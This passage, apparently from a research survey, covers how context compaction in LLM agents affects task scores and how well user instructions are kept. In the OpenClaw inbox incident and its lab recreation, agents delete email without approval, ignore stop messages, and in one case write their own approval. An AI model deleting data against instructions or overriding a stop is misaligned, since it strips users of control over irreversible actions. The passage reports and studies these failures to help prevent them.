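Salle and colleagues explain the contrast between scores and rules by what the agent can recover after a summary omits it. If a summary leaves out how a function works, the agent can open the file and read it. The file is then an observation that corrects the agent's belief. A rule against using the internet isn't in the file, so the agent can't recover it that way. They also found a similar pattern in real coding sessions, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work far more often than descriptions of what to build.

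Their saved-history variant made every detail recoverable in principle but didn't raise scores. One likely reason is that the agent's files already held most of what it needed. The agent also has to open a saved copy to benefit from it.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested recoverability more directly and with newer models. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without compaction. They then stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It finished 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best summariser, and 59.5% with summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol.

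Results differed greatly depending on where the agent's progress was stored. The table compares web research, where evidence exists mainly in the conversation, with coding, where the agent's edits are saved in files. The last two columns show how the coding agent did without a summary.

| Compaction point | Research with summary | Coding with summary | Coding with edited files only | Coding with original files only |
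|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Compacting later hurt performance on research tasks but not on coding tasks, although the history was longer in both cases. Three-quarters of the way through a coding task, agents given only the edited files succeeded 71.9% of the time, and adding the summary raised that by 14 percentage points. A summary can record things the files don't show, such as which fixes the agent has already rejected.

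The test is harsh, so the absolute scores probably overstate the harm in normal use. Some coding histories were only about 2,300 tokens long, so their summaries were limited to about 230 tokens. The agent also got no more actions than the original run had needed from that point, though even an agent with its full history might sometimes need a few more on a second attempt.

### Compacting after every action

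In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable result by giving agents more freedom. They compared full histories with frequent compaction on six benchmarks of long tasks, with compaction thresholds as low as 6,000 tokens. Across all settings, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 3.7 points below and 5.6 points above its full-history result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 3.3 points below and 4.4 points above its own.

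They then made the agents compact after every single action.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Compaction after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified), Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified), GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 84.3% |

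This is as close as a language-model agent comes to a filter that projects its belief after every observation, and the errors evidently didn't build up enough to ruin the work. The agents could reread files, however, and didn't have to match the length of an earlier run. Their summaries also followed a careful format that included the current plan, the requirements for finishing and pointers to useful files. But on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require searching Wikipedia, both models lost between one and four points at every threshold. This fits the idea that evidence gathered by searching is harder to recover than edits to a file.

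Compaction can even help, because models reason worse over long inputs. *AutoCompact* (2026) trained a coding agent to decide when to compact, and the agent did better even though its full history would have fitted in the context window. Some of that gain may come from the training rather than the shorter input.

None of this shows whether newer models are better at keeping rules. Belcak and colleagues put the original task back into every new context, and Chen and colleagues also kept it word for word. Both designs prevent the loss that Salle and colleagues measured, and developers could easily do the same. This wouldn't protect an instruction the user adds later unless the program also keeps that message.

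### Repeated work

Even when an agent can recover lost information, doing so takes time. *T1* (2026) describes an accidental example from the training of a command-line agent. Mismatched length settings caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail, and the agent kept only a short fragment of its history. It repeated work it had already finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

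Omissions and misstatements in a summary can do different kinds of harm. In the failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, agents were 18 points more likely to repeat completed work if the summary had omitted something critical. If the summary presented a tentative conclusion as settled, they were more likely to stop early with a wrong result. Such overstatement appeared in 57% of the runs that failed early and in 46% of those that ran out of actions.

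Agents may also repeat work even when the summary has kept the result. *Same Context, Different Agents* tested data-analysis agents on seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Most models kept 92–100% of their computed values at each rewrite. Compaction changed average accuracy by at most two points for any group of models, but it multiplied the cost per task by 1.2 to 1.8. The cost rose despite shorter prompts because the agent had to write a new memory after every step, and output tokens cost more than input tokens.

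Models repeated actions for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash mostly did so to fetch information that a rewrite had dropped. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 81% of repeated actions rechecked a value that was still in memory. In one task, GPT-5.5 recorded its answer by the ninth call and then used about 300 more actions verifying it. On one of the five benchmarks, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs with compaction reached at least 100 model calls, while none did without compaction.

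### Hiding old output instead of summarising it

If agents can usually fetch old information again, a program could delete old tool output without writing a summary. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on SWE-bench Verified that tested observation masking, which replaces tool outputs older than a set number of turns with a placeholder. It solved about as many tasks as summarising and cost less. The runs were much shorter than those on PaperBench or ProgramBench, and both methods kept the original instructions. On PaperBench, Salle and colleagues' own variant, which combined pruning with summaries, scored about the same as summaries alone.

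In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) chose what to delete by how easily the agent could recover it. Their agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action. When the history exceeds 80,000 tokens, ordinary code first deletes old actions, such as file edits, because their effects are already saved. It deletes exploration later and never deletes the user's messages. The model doesn't rewrite the history, so this step can't introduce a false statement.

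With this method, GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one session of about 80 million tokens. It solved 68.3%, compared with 68.4% when each task had a fresh session. The tasks were independent, so this result shows that old material didn't interfere with new tasks, but not that the agent could remember it. Lowering the limit to about 50,000 tokens didn't measurably reduce accuracy, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent explored the same code again.

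### Adding learned memory to a summary

*REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the summary and added information that words might not capture well. At each compaction, a separate network reads the history and the new summary, then produces up to 4,096 vectors that the language model receives along with the summary. The network is trained to minimize the KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions and those it would have made with the full history. A filter's projection also uses KL divergence, but to compare beliefs about the world instead of predictions of text.

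The memory improved scores on all four agent benchmarks that they tried.

| Benchmark and model | Summary only | Summary and learned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflows (AutomationBench), Qwen3.8-27B | 35.5 | 45.3 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench), Qwen3.8-27B | 33.4 | 41.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp), Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp), GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.9 | 89.0 |
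| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9 | 76.4 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.3 | 87.6 |

The first two gains are the most reliable, because they are averages over five runs that varied by little more than a point. The Terminal-Bench gains come from single runs and amount to only three or four tasks. On the web-research and command-line benchmarks, agents with the learned memory also produced 18–30% fewer repeated tool outputs and 25–50% fewer errors. This suggests they made better use of what they had already tried.

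Extra space alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit. In a separate test on long document collections, Xia and colleagues compared adding the vectors with adding an equal length of text to the written summary. The extra text left the accuracy of source citations at about 57 on a 100-point scale, while the vectors raised it to 61. In the four agent benchmarks, both versions of the agent could also search the exact history, so the vectors helped even when the original was available. But users can't read the vectors to check whether a rule is still there, and at the next compaction the network builds new vectors partly from the old ones.

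## Observation: instructions lost in deployed agents

Users may give an agent standing instructions, such as to ask before deleting anything. On benchmarks, summaries often omitted such instructions, but those tasks ran without a user. There is much less evidence from ordinary use, and the best-known case is a single accident.

### The deleted inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using it to sort her email. She asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting email. Willison (2026) reprints her account and describes her screenshot.

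The screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it to stop three times, but the commands continued. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had to run to her Mac mini and kill the processes. The number of emails lost is uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports thousands, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) refers only to an attempt.

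Yue wrote that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real one "was too huge and triggered compaction", which lost the instruction. This is a plausible inference, but none of these accounts includes the summary, so they can't confirm that the instruction was missing from it. Windows Central reports that Yue had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings files. When someone suggested that such an instruction had caused the problem, she replied that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out.

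The agent later admitted breaking Yue's instruction, but this is weak evidence about the cause because she had already told it that it seemed to be deleting emails without approval. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages she sent during the deletion telling it to stop. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but all of her messages included other words.

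Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue's post reached nearly 10 million views. It probably spread because of her job, so its reach isn't evidence of how often such accidents happen.

### Recreating the accident

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails totalling about 157,000 tokens. The agent had to suggest emails to delete but not delete any until told to. When its history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. A script then told the agent to continue, but never approved a deletion.

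| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the instruction was missing from the summary. One summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then removed ten messages.

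The 100 sessions are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues made 20 runs up to the first compaction, then continued from each summary five times with different phrases, such as "Keep going" and "Go on". The instruction survived in 5 of the 20 summaries, and so in 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The gap is large, but the lower rate comes from only five summaries. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but there were only 20 runs, and if the true rate were 10%, 20 runs would still show no deletions about 12% of the time.

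No agent worked through the whole inbox without compaction, so some deletions might have happened even without it as the agent neared the end of its task. The sessions with the restated instruction are a better comparison because they started from the same summaries and mailboxes. Restating the instruction prevented more than half of the deletions. In the other 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the instruction was in its input. One agent wrote something like an approval itself and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

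OpenClaw's prompt already has a heading for any constraints and preferences the user mentioned, but the model left the instruction out of 15 of the 20 summaries.

### Fifteen rules in long histories

Wang and colleagues then built a wider test, ConPact, with 15 rules, such as never sending emails on the user's behalf, using metric units, or replying only in bullet points. They inserted each rule into 50 histories from each of three datasets, covering chat, work with software tools, and web research. In the standard version, the rule came in the user's first message, introduced by "For the rest of this session". After one compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the rule. In a check of 50 summaries, its judgments all matched a human's.

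The table shows the share of rules retained. Histories had about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Compaction method | Software tools | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
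| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deleting less important words (LLMLingua-2) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues report average retention of 17%, which matches the unweighted average of these 24 figures. GPT-5.4-mini retains about 50% on average, the open models about 9%, and the two methods that don't write a summary almost nothing. Even with the same model and prompt, retention ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the type of history, so the overall average is a poor predictor of retention in any particular product.

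Retention fell as histories grew. With 10,000 tokens of software-tool history, it was about 90%. The summaries hardly lengthened as the history grew tenfold, so far more material had to fit alongside the rule in nearly the same space. Retention also depended on the rule's position. The next table gives retention for gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt on the same type of history.

| Where the user stated the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
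|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle message | 70% | 57% |
| Latest message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between a rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. This fits the pattern, because halving the history brings an early rule much closer to the request but barely moves a late one. If competition for space were the whole explanation, a shorter history should have helped late rules too.

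Users can make an agent slightly more likely to retain a rule. Calling the rule important raised retention from 9% to 22% for gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt, and also adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 24%. Repeating a rule at different points in the conversation helped too, though most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions and there was little more after 30.

### Forgotten rules and disobeyed rules

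To test whether lost rules affected behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a request and two possible responses, only one of which followed the rule. Without the rule, the model chose that response about half the time. With the full history, including the rule, it did so 59–71% of the time. So a rule given 100,000 tokens earlier had only a weak effect even when compaction had removed nothing. Placing the rule directly after a summary raised the rate to at least 93%.

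In a further test, the model could write its own response or call a tool, and another model judged the result. The tested model followed the rule 73% of the time with the full history, 32% with the summary and almost always when the rule was restated. The test covered only six of the 15 rules, but it suggests that the multiple-choice format didn't create the effect.

The inserted rules are imperfect test material because the assistant's replies in each history came from conversations without them. A history might therefore contain a request for metric units followed by pages of answers in feet, and a summariser could reasonably treat the rule as no longer applying.

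Wang and colleagues therefore collected 126 existing instructions from GitHub issues (requests to fix or change software), along with the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. One instruction told the developer to ignore certain error messages about sending tracing data. No method retained more than 28.6% of the instructions. Keeping only the last five turns still retained 17.5%, because agents sometimes restated an instruction while working.

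Losing these instructions did less harm than losing the inserted ones. LLMLingua-2 retained under 1% of them, yet the model still chose the obedient response 80% of the time, compared with 98% when the instruction appeared after the compacted text. Many of the instructions probably asked for what a sensible programmer would do anyway. The rules most at risk are ones that go against the agent's usual behaviour, such as waiting for permission before doing something it could do at once.

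### Keeping rules in a separate list

Asking more firmly for constraints helped, but most were still lost. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every continuing user requirement. In the chat histories, retention rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The other remedy uses a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives and copy any lasting rule to a list. After compaction, a program adds this list to the summary. This model retained 90–95% of the rules in the three datasets, and average compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per history. The summariser never rewrites the list, so repeated compaction shouldn't erode it.

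The test favors the extractor because its rules begin with "For the rest of this session", and most users don't announce rules that way. The reported results don't cover the 126 GitHub instructions. The extractor is prompted to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task and to discard uncertain cases. Yue's instruction concerned one inbox, so the extractor might have skipped it. The published procedure has no step for removing a rule that the user later withdraws.

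### Instructions in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between real users and coding agents. They took 44 Claude Code sessions with at least one compaction and used Claude Sonnet 5 to identify instructions still in force at compaction, which yielded 269. They then used Sonnet to judge whether the next summary preserved each instruction, and it classified 81% as preserved.

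| Type of instruction | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| Feature requests (what to build) | 6.2% |
| Process instructions (how to work) | 35.9% |
| Exclusions (what not to do or touch) | 36.8% |
| All instructions, including other types | 19% |

Summaries dropped process instructions and exclusions about six times as often as feature requests. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the summariser keeping the information needed to continue the task. An agent can continue without the user's instruction to let them review each phase, but not without a description of what to build.

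The exact rates are uncertain. There were only 39 process instructions, of which 14 disappeared. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second judge, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, though feature requests still survived best. The two judges agreed on 89% of the instructions.

It is also unclear how much harm the losses did. Half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. The agent broke 7 of the other 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for instructions the summary had kept. That difference could easily be chance. For process instructions, the agent broke 4 of 7 dropped ones and 3 of 19 kept ones. This is more suggestive, but the numbers are tiny, and process instructions showed the most striking difference of several categories.

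### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two figures describe different summarisers. ConPact's average includes several fairly small models and two methods that write no summary, while the SWE-chat summaries came from a commercial coding agent. ConPact's compacted texts were also only about 1/180 of the original length. If Claude Code cut histories to about a sixth, the ratio Dennis and colleagues used in their experiment, a 100,000-token history would leave a summary of about 17,000 tokens, compared with about 550 at ConPact's ratio.

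The histories differ as well. Each of ConPact's chat histories joins about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a rule from the first may look out of date by the last. This can't fully explain the poor retention, because most methods also did badly on the 100,000-token research histories, which were unbroken. But ConPact normally placed the rule at the beginning, where retention was lowest, whereas real users give instructions throughout a session.

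ConPact's 15 rules all concern how the agent should behave, while more than a third of the SWE-chat instructions were feature requests. This difference explains only part of the gap, since about 64% of SWE-chat's process instructions and exclusions survived.

The counting methods may also have favoured SWE-chat. Wang and colleagues knew which rules they had planted, so they could count every loss. Salle and colleagues relied on a model to find the instructions first, and a summariser would probably also notice an instruction clear enough for that model to find. Their judge also counted an instruction as kept if the summary only implied it, while ConPact's judge required the summary to state it.

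These differences occur together, so the published results can't show how much each one contributes. Running Claude Code's summariser on ConPact's histories, with the same judge, would at least isolate the effect of the summariser.

### What current products preserve

Whether an instruction survives also depends on where the user wrote it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder after compaction, so rules written there don't depend on the summary. But rules tied to particular files enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction then summarises them along with everything else. Anthropic advises users to move a rule to the main CLAUDE.md file if it has to last.

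After compaction, Claude Code also rereads up to five of the most recently modified files it used in the session. If a file has more than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its location. Claude Code also reloads skills, which are instruction files for particular kinds of task, but it cuts off the ends of long ones and drops the oldest if the total is too large. Instructions typed into the conversation have none of these protections, although users can tell the summariser what to focus on when they start a compaction themselves.

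OpenAI's compaction service appears to protect typed instructions better. In an example published by OpenAI, the user's message stays in plain text beside an encrypted item that holds the rest of the state. seratch (2025), a contributor to OpenAI's agent software, also says that everything except user messages goes into the encrypted item. An instruction like Yue's would then survive word for word. Rules that the agent read in a file would not have this protection.

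Developers knew of the risk before Yue's accident. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide the company has since archived, lists "subtle constraints may vanish" among the drawbacks of summaries.

In an informal test from October 2026, described in *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, rulestack compacted Claude Code sessions eight times. The main CLAUDE.md file came back every time, but a skill used earlier in the session was missing twice, although according to the documentation it should have been restored. This is one developer's anecdote, and both failures occurred when the developer resumed a session through a particular command.

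### Reports of repeated compaction

ConPact and the SWE-chat analysis each check whether a single summary preserves an instruction, and the inbox experiment compacted each history only once, so they can't show whether losses in ordinary use level off or continue as compaction repeats. The evidence on repeated compaction outside the laboratory is mainly anecdotes from individual users.

*The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes an interactive thriller played with Claude models over more than 6,000 messages and at least six compactions. After each of the first four, the app gave the model a summary and a file said to contain the full conversation. After a later compaction, the file went back only to that night. Claude Opus 5.5 had lost events from a few scenes earlier and guessed one of them wrongly, so the user had to retell the story.

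The model couldn't read the old messages through the app either, because a safety filter had flagged the chat. EshAlora doesn't know whether the flag or a recent change to the app removed the file's older contents. Another chat, which had not been flagged, kept its full record through a compaction. The failure concerned story events, not instructions, but it shows that reversible compression can rely on a brief summary only while the archive behind it remains available.

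Schwartz reports a better outcome in *Surviving the 200k-Token Lobotomy*. A coding agent kept its progress in files, so it went through two compactions of about 230,000 tokens each during one task without losing a step. Like the benchmark scores, this success doesn't show that the agent would have remembered an instruction given only in conversation.
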